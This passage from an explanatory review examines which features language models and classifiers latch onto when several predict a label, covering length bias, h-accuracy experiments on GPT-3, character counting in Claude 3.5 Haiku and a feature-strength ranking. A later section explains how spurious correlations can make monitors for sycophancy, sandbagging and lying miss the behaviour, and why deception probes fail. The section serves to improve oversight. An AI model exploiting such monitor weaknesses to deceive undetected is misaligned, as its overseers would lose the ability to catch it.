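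which agree with each other and almost exactly with the average of 20.53 words for true texts in the test set. If the pools were under 1% of the class, there would be no reason for the sums to match.

The table gives the difference in average length between the two classes of demonstrations, in words, for the prompts in which the false texts were the long ones:

| Dataset | Eight shortest and eight longest | Shortest and longest quarter | Shorter and longer half | Shortest and longest three quarters |
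|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 159.6 | 34.5 | 21.3 | 11.1 |
| RTE | 197.1 | 89.9 | 50.6 | 30.1 |
| WNLI | 62.0 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| HANS | 14.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| MRPC | 50.9 | 29.4 | 20.7 | 12.6 |
| PAWS-X | 55.3 | 27.8 | 18.3 | 9.3 |

Llama 3 showed a length bias on HANS and PAWS-X at every level, and the bias was stronger where the difference in length was larger. Schoch and Ji highlight HANS, reporting that a difference of about 3 words was enough to produce the bias in the three-quarters condition. Their table gives 2.3 words for that condition, or 1.6 when the true texts were longer. The averages add up so exactly that they seem to describe the whole pools, so the gap in the few prompts the models saw may have been slightly larger or smaller.

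The fractions are much larger than the printed percentages, so the result matters more for ordinary prompts. With pools of three quarters, a text from the middle half of the range can end up in either class, so length no longer separates the labels. If lengths are roughly normally distributed, as the HANS averages suggest, the correlation between length and label is about 0.93 for pools of a quarter, 0.80 for a half and 0.50 for three quarters. A correlation of 0.5 is about the significance threshold for 16 examples, so length will reach it by chance in about one random prompt in 20. If a model reacts to a correlation of this size, users will sometimes bias it without doing anything unusual.

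### Whether length itself is the cause

The longest and shortest texts in a dataset differ in more than length. In SST-2, the shortest demonstrations average 10 words including the fixed question, so the texts themselves can be only a few words long. These are fragments, while the longest texts are full sentences with several clauses. A model could rely on the number of commas, the number of names or whether the text is a complete sentence, and its accuracy would still vary with length as Schoch and Ji observed.

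HANS has its own problem because a program generated its sentences from templates. The shortest texts labeled "true" all have the same length, so they probably come from only a few templates. A model might learn to associate a certain sentence pattern with "true". Or it might learn no rule and give each new text the label of the demonstrations it most resembles, in which case length would matter only as part of the resemblance.

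For the biased prompts, a dataset has only one set of eight longest and eight shortest texts for each assignment of the labels, apart from ties. The four trials averaged for each result can therefore differ in little besides the order of the demonstrations. If something other than length in those 16 texts pushed the model towards an answer, averaging the trials wouldn't remove that effect.

The results from the wider pools partly address this. Texts from the middle of the range are not fragments or oddities, and different draws give different texts, yet the bias on HANS and PAWS-X remained. But longer texts have more commas and clauses even among ordinary texts. To isolate length, an experimenter would have to vary it while holding the rest fixed, for instance by padding a text with filler words, or match the texts on length and see whether the effect disappears.

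A model that uses length isn't always making a mistake. Schoch and Ji note that length can help identify a text's author or detect deception. Some writers favour long sentences, so sentence length is good evidence of authorship. But under Eisenstein's criterion, a feature is spurious if changing it wouldn't change the correct label. Length would therefore count as spurious here, because shortening an author's sentences doesn't change who wrote them. The criterion works better when the text determines the label, as with sentiment, than when the fact behind the label came first and shaped the text.

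### How a model can measure length

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which don't give the tokens' lengths in characters, so it isn't obvious that a model can use length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. The paper studies line breaking rather than classification, but it shows that information about length can be available to a model.

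Much of the text in a model's training data wraps at a fixed width, including old emails, source code and court rulings. To predict where a line ends, the model needs the number of characters since the last line break, the usual width of a line and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found the following steps:

1. The vector that represents a token when it enters the model already reflects the token's length in characters.
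2. In the first two layers, several attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) estimate the length of the line so far. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of about four characters, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
3. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the count is getting close to it.
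4. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word combine, and the model predicts a line break if the word doesn't fit.

The model's internal activity encodes the number of characters fairly precisely. A linear regression on the activity after one of the first layers predicts the number with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A classifier that chooses among counts from 1 to 150 is typically off by about five characters.

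A model may not use every quantity that researchers can read from its activity, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing the internal character count affected the model's output. When they deleted the part of the activity that holds the count, predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the internal count for a 42-character line with the average pattern for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, although the text was the same.

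Inserting the string "@@" into ordinary text can also disrupt the model's count. The string separates sections in records of code changes, where it makes sense to restart the count. In ordinary text, some of the counting heads attended to it as if it were a line break, and the model became much worse at predicting the real line break. The string also disrupted the model's answers when it was asked directly which of two texts was shorter, which suggests that the model uses a similar count to compare texts.

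In a prompt with one review per line, this mechanism would provide most of what a length rule requires. Line-break tokens have their own features for the length of the line they end, so the break after each review could encode the review's length. The four film reviews from the first prompt have 113, 22, 111 and 23 characters. All are within the study's range, and an error of five characters is negligible compared with a difference of almost 90. Even the 2.3-word difference on HANS is about 12 characters, which is still larger than the error.

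The study doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the length of a demonstration with its label. Models get constant practice at breaking lines but much less at sorting texts by length. The study also covers lines of at most 150 characters, whereas the long demonstrations in RTE averaged around 200 words. For texts that long, a model would need some other measure, such as the number of tokens between one label and the next. Still, counting isn't limited to large models. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny ones can learn line breaking, so the models that Schoch and Ji tested very probably can too.

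The finding is also relevant to the proposal that models give simpler rules higher prior odds. Length is simple in one sense, because the model has a good estimate of it after a layer or two. That would raise the prior odds of a length rule, though factors other than ease of computation could also affect those odds.

### Using demonstrations to offset a fine-tuned bias

If 16 demonstrations can introduce a length bias into a model's answers, they might also be able to remove one. Schoch and Ji tested this on the Llama 3 and GPT-Neo models they had fine-tuned on length-biased texts. They gave the models either 16 random demonstrations or 16 with the opposite correlation. For example, a model fine-tuned on short true texts and long false ones would get a prompt with long true texts and short false ones.

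Random demonstrations largely removed the bias in the main results, which are for Llama 3 on HANS, PAWS-X and WNLI. Reversed demonstrations didn't work, even though every one of them contradicts what the model learned in fine-tuning, because the models picked up the correlation in the prompt and became biased in the other direction.

The grid of conflict examples explains the difference. In a random prompt from a dataset where length is unrelated to the label, about eight of the 16 demonstrations fit the length rule from fine-tuning and about eight fit its reverse, so only the intended rule fits all 16. In a reversed prompt, all 16 contradict the length rule from fine-tuning, but they all fit its reverse as well as the intended rule. That prompt is therefore as underspecified as the one with the four film reviews, but with the labels reversed.

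The paper's title calls this unlearning, though the demonstrations don't change the model's weights. The bias from fine-tuning presumably remains and would return in a prompt without demonstrations. The bias was also light, since it came from only 200 examples. Schoch and Ji suggest that the model may already know the task from its original training and that the demonstrations bring this knowledge back, but they leave open whether such knowledge can generally override what a model learns in fine-tuning.

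Schoch and Ji point out that random selection also works only if the source is balanced. All seven of their datasets are nearly balanced. In the test sets, the average lengths of the two classes differ by at most 3.4 words, and in PAWS-X they are identical. On the review website where length matches sentiment 90% of the time, a random draw of 16 would contain only one or two conflict examples on average, so a user who added those 16 examples to the prompt to correct a length bias could easily make it worse.

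## Prompts in which two features predict the label equally well

Schoch and Ji measured how much a correlation with length shifts a model's answers, while Si and colleagues tested which of two features a model follows when both fit the demonstrations. In one of their prompts, every review labelled 1 is a positive film review and every review labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on the sentiment or on the subject. They then gave the model conflict examples, where the two features predict different labels (positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews), and counted how often its answer matched each feature.

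They call this measure h-accuracy. For a feature $h$ it is

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)],$$

where $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test texts, $f(x)$ is the model's prediction, and the term in the sum is 1 if the prediction matches the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Every prediction on a conflict example matches exactly one of the two features, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. If a model labels 900 of 1,200 conflict examples by sentiment, its sentiment accuracy is 75% and its subject accuracy is 25%.

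A score of 50% is harder to interpret. A model could get it by following each feature half of the time, by guessing, or by always answering "1", since half of the test texts have label 1 under either feature. H-accuracy therefore measures a preference only if the model can judge both features, which matters for the harder tasks.

### The design

Si and colleagues paired the label that each dataset normally uses with a series of alternative features:

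| Task | Texts | Dataset's own label | Alternative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews, Yelp reviews | Positive or negative | Source, length, final punctuation mark, the word "food" or "nice", words in capitals |
| Toxicity | Online comments (CivilComments) | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned; length; words in capitals |
| Inference | Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Entailed or not | Genre, length, negation, word overlap |
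| Question answering | Passages with a yes-or-no question (BoolQ) | Yes or no | Question word, word overlap, question structure, passage length |

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight with both features equal to 0 and eight with both equal to 1. The labels were the digits 0 and 1, and the prompt contained no instructions. For each pair of features, the researchers drew three random sets of demonstrations and averaged the results on 1,200 conflict examples, half with only the first feature equal to 1 and half with only the second equal to 1.

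The experiments, run in January 2023, tested two versions of GPT-3. They were davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions. The experiments mostly excluded smaller models, which often do no better than chance on tasks like inference.

### Which feature won

The table gives the percentage of conflict examples that each model labelled by the dataset's own label. The remainder went to the alternative feature.

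| Task | davinci: average | davinci: lowest and highest | text-davinci-002: average | text-davinci-002: lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3 | 56.1 (source), 98.4 (length) | 97.3 | 92.4 (source), 99.1 (punctuation) |
| Toxicity | 45.8 | 32.4 (capitals), 53.0 (race) | 45.9 | 42.0 (religion), 50.9 (race) |
| Inference | 31.9 | 11.5 (genre), 58.1 (negation) | 66.1 | 60.8 (overlap), 72.7 (length) |
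| Question answering | 38.2 | 34.0 (structure), 41.1 (overlap) | 73.4 | 68.0 (structure), 79.7 (question word) |

Sentiment beat length, punctuation and keywords by a wide margin in both models, so a GPT-3 model given the four film reviews from the first prompt would very probably have sorted by sentiment. The only close result was between sentiment and the source of the review, in davinci.

The models differed on sentence pairs and questions. Text-davinci-002 followed the dataset's own label in every comparison, while davinci mostly followed the alternative. Si and colleagues describe davinci's preference as a tendency towards shallow features, such as word overlap (whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first). That description is only partly right, because the feature davinci followed most on MultiNLI was genre, at 88.5%, and telling a government report from fiction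 is not as shallow a judgement as counting words. Davinci followed length 52.3% of the time, which is close to a tie, and followed negation less often than the dataset's label. The researchers suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, which would explain why it settled on entailment.

Neither model had a clear overall preference in the toxicity task, though davinci leaned towards length (63.4%) and capitals (67.6%). text-davinci-002 could recognise the alternative features. With help from the prompt, it labelled up to 94.3% of conflict examples by religion, but at most 66.8% by toxicity. Toxicity, as defined in the dataset, seems to have been harder to judge than religion.

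### Four ways to change the preference

If a model prefers the wrong feature, a user can try to change the prompt. Si and colleagues compared four remedies, each applied separately and in both directions (towards the dataset's own label and towards the alternative feature):

- **Meaningful label words** replace the digits. For sentiment they are "positive" and "negative", and for the length of a review "short" and "long".
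- **An instruction** at the top of the prompt names the feature and explains the labels.
- **A templated explanation** comes between each text and its label, for example a sentence stating that the review ends with an exclamation mark and that the answer is therefore 1. The model then has to write such a sentence for the new text before it gives a label.
- **Conflict examples**, labelled by the intended feature, replace eight of the 16 demonstrations.

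The average changes in h-accuracy for the intended feature, in percentage points, were as follows. (The columns for the dataset's own label leave out sentiment, where there was almost no room for improvement.)

| | davinci, towards the dataset's label | davinci, towards the alternative | text-davinci-002, towards the dataset's label | text-davinci-002, towards the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
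| Accuracy with no remedy | 39.5% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +15.6 | +7.1 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +14.3 | +6.9 | +33.8 |
| Conflict examples | +12.9 | +18.6 | +9.4 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci, as one might expect of a model without instruction training. Every remedy helped text-davinci-002 on average, but the largest gain raised its use of the alternative feature to only 64.3%. The remedies worked best where the model initially had little preference between the two features, as with toxicity, or already favored the alternative feature.

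Conflict examples were surprisingly not the best remedy for text-davinci-002, even though they are the only remedy that adds labelled texts as evidence about the rule. The most extreme case is final punctuation in the sentiment task. With eight conflict examples in the prompt, the punctuation rule fits all 16 labels and the sentiment rule fits only eight, no better than guessing. Text-davinci-002 still labelled 98.0% of the conflict examples by sentiment. In the Bayesian example with 10% wrong labels, each conflict example multiplied the odds in favour of punctuation by 9, so eight would multiply them by about 43 million. Either the model had an enormous prior against punctuation or, more plausibly, it hardly treated punctuation as a possible rule.

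When the alternative feature was the source of the review, the same remedy raised accuracy on that feature from 7.6% to 99.3%. A model's training data contains many texts sorted into film and restaurant reviews, and probably very few sorted by their last character. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that their small networks failed on concepts absent from training. Si and colleagues similarly conclude from the averages that in-context learning may work partly by recognising known tasks, so a label word that names the task can have more effect than eight informative demonstrations.

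### Length in MultiNLI

Length was one of the hardest features to get the model to use. In MultiNLI, the length feature is whether the second sentence is shorter than the first. Without any intervention, text-davinci-002 labelled 27.3% of the conflict examples by length. Meaningful label words lowered this by 4.5 points, while an instruction raised it by 6.8, conflict examples by 12.8 and explanations by 26.5. Si and colleagues conclude that it is difficult under all conditions to steer the model towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and overlap.

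Their results for length in the other three tasks don't entirely support this. The table gives the percentage of conflict examples that text-davinci-002 labelled by length:

| Task | Label words | No remedy | With label words | With instruction | With explanation | With conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "short", "long" | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Toxicity | "short", "long" | 54.1 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 96.4 | 69.0 |
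| Inference (MultiNLI) | "yes", "no" | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Question answering | "long", "short" | 25.4 | 64.0 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 37.9 |

Label words failed only in MultiNLI, where the prompt had the question "Shorter?" and the labels were "yes" and "no" instead of "short" and "long". These labels may well have suggested the wrong task, because "yes" and "no" are also natural answers to whether one sentence follows from another. Si and colleagues used the same words, after the question "Entailed?", to steer towards entailment. Other MultiNLI features with "yes" and "no" labels also did badly (overlap lost 3.2 points and negation 0.9), whereas labels that name the genre added 66.8 points for government against fiction and 58.2 for government against telephone. The drop of 4.5 points is also small for an average over three sets of demonstrations, so it might be noise.

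The label words can't be the whole explanation, because the other remedies for length were also weaker in MultiNLI than in the toxicity task. Comparing the lengths of two sentences may be harder than judging whether a comment has more than 40 words. The results with explanations suggest this too. With this remedy, the model has to write whether the second sentence is shorter before it answers. It brought a gain of 26.5 points in MultiNLI, but only to 53.8%, hardly better than guessing, while the equivalent in the toxicity task reached 96.4%. In MultiNLI the model may have stopped using entailment without being able to compare the lengths.

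Two other weak results may come from mistakes in the prompts, if the lists in the paper's appendix match what the models saw. In the toxicity task, the explanation for words in capitals is the same for both labels, so it can't help a model tell them apart. It raised text-davinci-002's accuracy for that feature by 0.8 points, compared with 42.4 points in the sentiment task, where the two explanations differ. For negation in MultiNLI, the label words are reversed. The instructions give the label 1 to sentences without a negation, but the label words turn 1 into "yes" after the question "Negation?"

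The instruction result for sentiment is probably the most relevant one for ordinary users. Text-davinci-002 was told to answer 1 if the review was shorter than 40 words and 0 if it was longer, and all 16 demonstrations agreed with this instruction. The model still labelled 81.1% of the conflict examples by sentiment, so an editor could not have relied on such an instruction to flag long reviews. The figure is out of date because newer models follow instructions much better.

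### Why length can lose to sentiment and still cause errors

A strong preference for sentiment over length seems to conflict with the length bias that Schoch and Ji found on HANS and PAWS-X. The two results are compatible if, as the Bayesian account predicts, length influences predictions most on tasks that are hard for the model.

The results for davinci show this in a single model. It followed length on 1.6% of the conflict examples when the other feature was sentiment, 52.3% when it was entailment, 62.2% when it was the answer to a question and 63.4% when it was toxicity. The definition of length varies a little between the tasks, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 points or more. Davinci was also poor at entailment. Even when eight conflict examples showed that entailment was the rule, it labelled only 53.2% of the test texts by entailment on average, so its apparent preference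 for other features was partly an inability to use this one.

Length can also influence a model that mostly follows the intended feature. With the original MultiNLI prompts, in which length and entailment always agree, text-davinci-002 gave 72.7% of the test texts the label that matches entailment and 27.3% the label that matches length. When eight of the 16 examples in the prompt were conflict examples labelled by entailment, length no longer predicted the label, but the model still gave 16.4% of the test texts the label that matches length, presumably because it sometimes misjudges entailment. The correlation in the original prompts therefore seems to have added about 11 points of error. This is a rough estimate, because the conflict examples might also have helped in other ways, for instance by resembling the test texts. In the sentiment task, the correlation with length can't have added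 more than 1.4 points.

Si and colleagues report which feature a model favors, while Schoch and Ji report whether its accuracy varies with length. A model that favors the intended feature can still be biased by Schoch and Ji's measure.

### People and models on the same ambiguous sentences

In all of these prompts except those with conflict examples, the labels can't determine which feature matters. Tamkin and colleagues studied what happens when an instruction or further examples can. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has three pairs of features: human or animal and indoor or outdoor location; religious leader and pronoun gender; and proper noun and negation. A program generates the sentences from templates.

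In the instruction test, people and models see one labelled sentence from each class and then a conflict example. For instance, after "The hawk is in the canyon" and "The director is in the museum", the conflict example might be "The hiker is in the meadow". An informative instruction names the feature that decides the label, while an uninformative one replaces that name with "[category withheld]". With the informative instruction, people were perfect on all tasks but one, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 came close. Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters but no training on human feedback, did relatively poorly, as did smaller models that had such training. A model needed both size and feedback training to follow a simple instruction reliably, which agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that instructions barely affected davinci.

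The human figures are based on few answers. Each person in the instruction test saw one prompt, and the researchers recruited 51 people for one version of the instruction and 33 for the other. Each of the six tasks therefore had at most about nine answers per version, including negation with the category withheld, where people scored perfectly. Nine guesses would all be right about once in 500 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with six tasks. But if people assume that negation decides the label, as the researchers suggest, they should do much worse than 50% on the paired task, where the proper noun decides the label and that assumption gives the wrong answer. The paper's discussion mentions only the perfect score.

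The test with up to 20 examples, in which text-davinci-002 outperformed people, had 96 participants, 16 for each feature, and each person worked through one sequence. Most spent four to eight minutes and did not seem to be guessing, but the researchers caution against calling the result superhuman, since participants may have been tired or distracted. The two features vary independently in these sequences, so about half of the sentences are conflict examples, the same share as in the strongest prompts of Si and colleagues. The features are also of roughly the same kind: whether a sentence's subject is human and whether its location is outdoors. Neither is as unusual a basis for a label as a final punctuation mark. The model's success with these features therefore doesn't conflict with its failure on punctuation.

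Tamkin and colleagues also tried to teach davinci to handle ambiguity. They fine-tuned it on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the remaining two. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the improvement came from the ambiguity in the training prompts.

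They also describe a case closer to office work, in which an employee asks text-davinci-002 for commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service and gives two demonstrations. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both choose a data centre in Japan. For a new person, the model could keep the Japanese data centre or pick one to match the person's name. It did both, and it switched to another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more demonstration with a name of the same origin and the Japanese data centre, the model was almost always right for other names of that origin. A single conflict example was enough here, whereas eight had no visible effect on the preference for sentiment over punctuation. The real commands are long and include many other settings, so an employee could easily miss the wrong region.

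### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Si and colleagues' experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and results from OpenAI's 2022 models are a poor guide to how current models would score. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which ranks 37 features, includes a small in-context check on a Qwen3 model from 2025, but that model has 1.7 billion parameters and can barely classify from examples.

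A few newer experiments use the same idea with simpler material. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fit both a simple and a complex Boolean function (a rule that turns a list of true-or-false values into a label). On inputs where the functions disagree, GPT-4 followed the simple one. It could also learn the complex function when only that one fit the examples, so it followed the simple one by preference. This supports the idea that simpler rules have higher prior odds, at least when neither rule is a familiar task.

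*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) tested a model on pairs of numbers. The demonstrations [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number". With such prompts, the model picked the even number in 0% of the test cases. When the demonstrations fit only the even-number rule, for instance with [3, 4] → 4 in place of [4, 3] → 4, it picked the even number in 94%. The model could use either feature, and reversing the order of the numbers in some demonstrations changed which one it used.

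Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison across several more recent models in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and a Claude model on toy objects, shown as photographs or described in text. In one task the model learns that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then has to name a yellow cube, which matches the dax in shape and the fep in colour. Overall the models preferred shape, as people do from an early age, and the models' preference was usually stronger with photographs than with text.

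In text, word order also mattered. The models relied more on shape after "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after "an object that has color red and shape cube". Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may use this order as a cue, since people tend to mention the most useful property first. The effects varied in size and direction between models and tasks, and in one task GPT-4o and Claude did not extend the new name to any object that matched on only one feature. Still, the result makes feature biases harder to predict, because a model's preference can depend on how the prompt describes the two features as well as on what the features are.

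## Which feature wins when two are confounded

GPT-3 tended to use sentiment rather than length, but this doesn't show which feature will win in another pair. The 2026 post on feature strength from the discussion forum LessWrong describes an attempt to predict the winner for any pair from a single number per feature. An automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did part of the work. The post's main results are for fine-tuned classifiers and linear probes, and in-context learning is only one check in its appendix. A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. It multiplies each of the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text) by a learned weight and adds up the results to choose a label.

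The post's main example is a classifier meant to tell code from prose. In its training data all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, so language predicts the label as well as the presence of code does:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, label X | Test |
| **English** | Test | Training, label Y |

The test cells contain only conflict examples. After fine-tuning on the other two cells, the model sorted the test passages by language.

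The author repeated this with 37 features. Some concern style, such as hedging or formal wording, and others concern content, such as medical topics or harmful advice. A few are marks that a program adds, such as a random string or a single emoji. The author could build all four cells for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. The author used each of these pairs twice, once with the correlation reversed (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. Most of the experiments used the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

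Passage length isn't one of the 37 ranked features. The author matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells, and found that length predicted the winner 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### One number per feature

The post measures a classifier's preference in log-odds. A label with probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, measured in nats. Zero nats means even odds, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Odds of 9 to 1 are therefore about 2.2 nats, and odds of 150 to 1 are about 5. For two features $A$ and $B$, the margin $M(A,B)$ is the log-odds of the label that matches $A$, averaged over the two test cells. If a classifier favoured the label that matches language by 6 nats on Spanish prose and by 4 on English code, the margin for language would be 5 nats.

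The author found that each feature can have a strength $s$ such that

$$M(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Each player has one rating, and the expected result of a game depends on the difference between the two players' ratings. If language beats code by 5 nats and code beats hedging by 2, language should beat hedging by about 7. Because only the differences matter, adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction.

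To test the strengths, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The test never left out a whole feature, so both features in the missing pair still had results against about 35 others. Someone with a new feature would have to test it against a few others before the method could predict anything about it.

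Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of some letters), which show in every line of a passage, are among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to itself as an AI are among the weakest. The order is similar in four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters. On 100 pairs, their probe rankings had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original (1 means the same order), and their fine-tuning rankings had 0.82 to 0.92. Probe and fine-tuning rankings correlate less with each other, at 0.63, so a feature's strength depends on the method.

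Some results don't fit a single number. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The formula predicts the same winner in both cases. Near ties were also unstable. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on them, the model gave almost every text the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed the winner.

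The author designed the experiments and wrote the post, but AI systems did most of the work in between, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. The biggest worry is how the passages were generated, because the author only spot-checked them. If Claude Haiku tended to write sad passages in shorter sentences, for instance, the measured strength of mood would include some of the strength of sentence length. Agreement between models wouldn't reveal such a flaw if they all read the same passages.

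### Why some features are stronger

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed vector. Measured from the centre of all passages, those with feature $A$ lie at $+\mathbf{a}/2$ and those without it at $-\mathbf{a}/2$, and feature $B$ adds $\pm\mathbf{b}/2$ in the same way. One training class has both features and the other has neither, so the class averages differ by $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, and the probe points roughly in that direction. A conflict example with $A$ but not $B$ lies at $(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})/2$, and the probe gives it the score

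$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}}{2} = \frac{|\mathbf{a}|^2-|\mathbf{b}|^2}{2}.$$

The score is positive if $\mathbf{a}$ is the longer vector, so the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more. The margin is also a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, as the strength formula requires. Reversing the correlation gives the same product, which is consistent with the finding that reversals almost never change the winner for a probe.

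Fine-tuning is harder to explain because planted words and strings are much stronger there than their effect on the average activations would suggest. Activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predict the fine-tuning strengths better than the average over the passage does (a rank correlation of 0.85 versus 0.63). The author guesses that a fine-tuned model can pick out a single informative word even when that word hardly affects the average.

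An older idea is that networks favour features that are already easy to decode from their activations. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. Before training, a linear classifier could decode colour best from the networks' activations, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the networks favoured shape. In some layers, the less favoured feature was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label.

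In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which of two features a small network uses to label strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The hard one depended on whether exactly one of two digits was 1, so neither digit was informative alone. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched 90%. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease of extraction "availability" and argues mathematically that a bias towards available features is inevitable in a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, but not in a linear one.

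In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, T5 and other models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They added a spurious feature, such as greater length or a particular word, to the grammatical sentences. They also measured how extractable each feature was, meaning how little data and effort a classifier needs to learn to detect it from the pretrained model. If the grammatical rule was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models learned the rule even from data in which the two always went together. If the rule was harder to extract, the models needed examples in which the two conflicted, and the harder it was by comparison, the more they needed. Across 20 pairs of features, the rank correlation between the rule's relative extractability and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for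 T5. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause.

A more recent experiment fits the same pattern. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations a model already knows, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some places and tested it on others. The more linear the original relation was in the model before fine-tuning, the better the new labels generalized to the test places, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations. Because there was only one rule to find, the experiment tests how well a model learns a feature, not which feature it relies on when two are available.

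### Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice

The weakness of these features matters for safety monitors, which are classifiers that detect bad behaviour in a model. Suppose developers collect examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and in all of them the user is openly seeking validation. The monitor may learn to recognise validation-seeking users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else. Developers who have no natural examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) might produce some artificially, and the monitor could learn to detect artificial text instead of sandbagging. In both cases the intended feature is probably the weaker one, which the author calls particularly concerning.

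Making the losing feature more extreme helped only a little. In one contest, the training data had emotional passages with false claims in one class and neutral passages with true claims in the other. A neutral test passage about ocean tides then made an absurdly false claim in every sentence, including one that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The classifier still favoured the label for neutral passages by 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1. Across the features that could vary in intensity, exaggerating the losing feature moved fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average and probes by only 0.22.

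The author suggests that if developers can't fully remove a correlation, a fine-tuned classifier may be easier to correct than a probe. Naming the intended feature in the training prompt moved most fine-tuned classifiers towards it but barely affected probes. With Qwen3.6-27B, naming the feature worked even for lying. All the safety-relevant features were also stronger under fine-tuning at that size, especially harmful advice, though most remained near the bottom.

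"Lying" here means that a passage written by another model contains a clearly false claim. Detecting this requires factual knowledge that a model with 1.7 billion parameters often lacks. A monitor that reads a model's activations while that same model is deceiving someone might have other signals, such as signs of intent. The test is also unusually hard because every training example contains either both the lie and its companion feature or neither.

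Research on real deception probes supports the worry but suggests that more varied training data can help. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that such probes fail even in straightforward scenarios, partly because of spurious correlations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they separate lying from other features. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traces the failures to overly narrow training data. When the training texts came in varied styles, probes on Gemma 3 models ranked a deceptive output above an honest one about 98% of the time, even in styles absent from the training data. A low feature strength for lying therefore means only that another feature tends to win when both fit the labels equally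 well, and a probe may still be able to detect lying.

### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is to add conflict examples labelled by the intended feature. The author tried this in cases where the intended feature had been losing, and found for both fine-tuning and probes that the effect depends on the number of conflict examples, not their share of the data. Twenty conflict examples would therefore help about as much among 2,000 texts as among 200. The Bayesian odds also depend only on the number of conflict examples.

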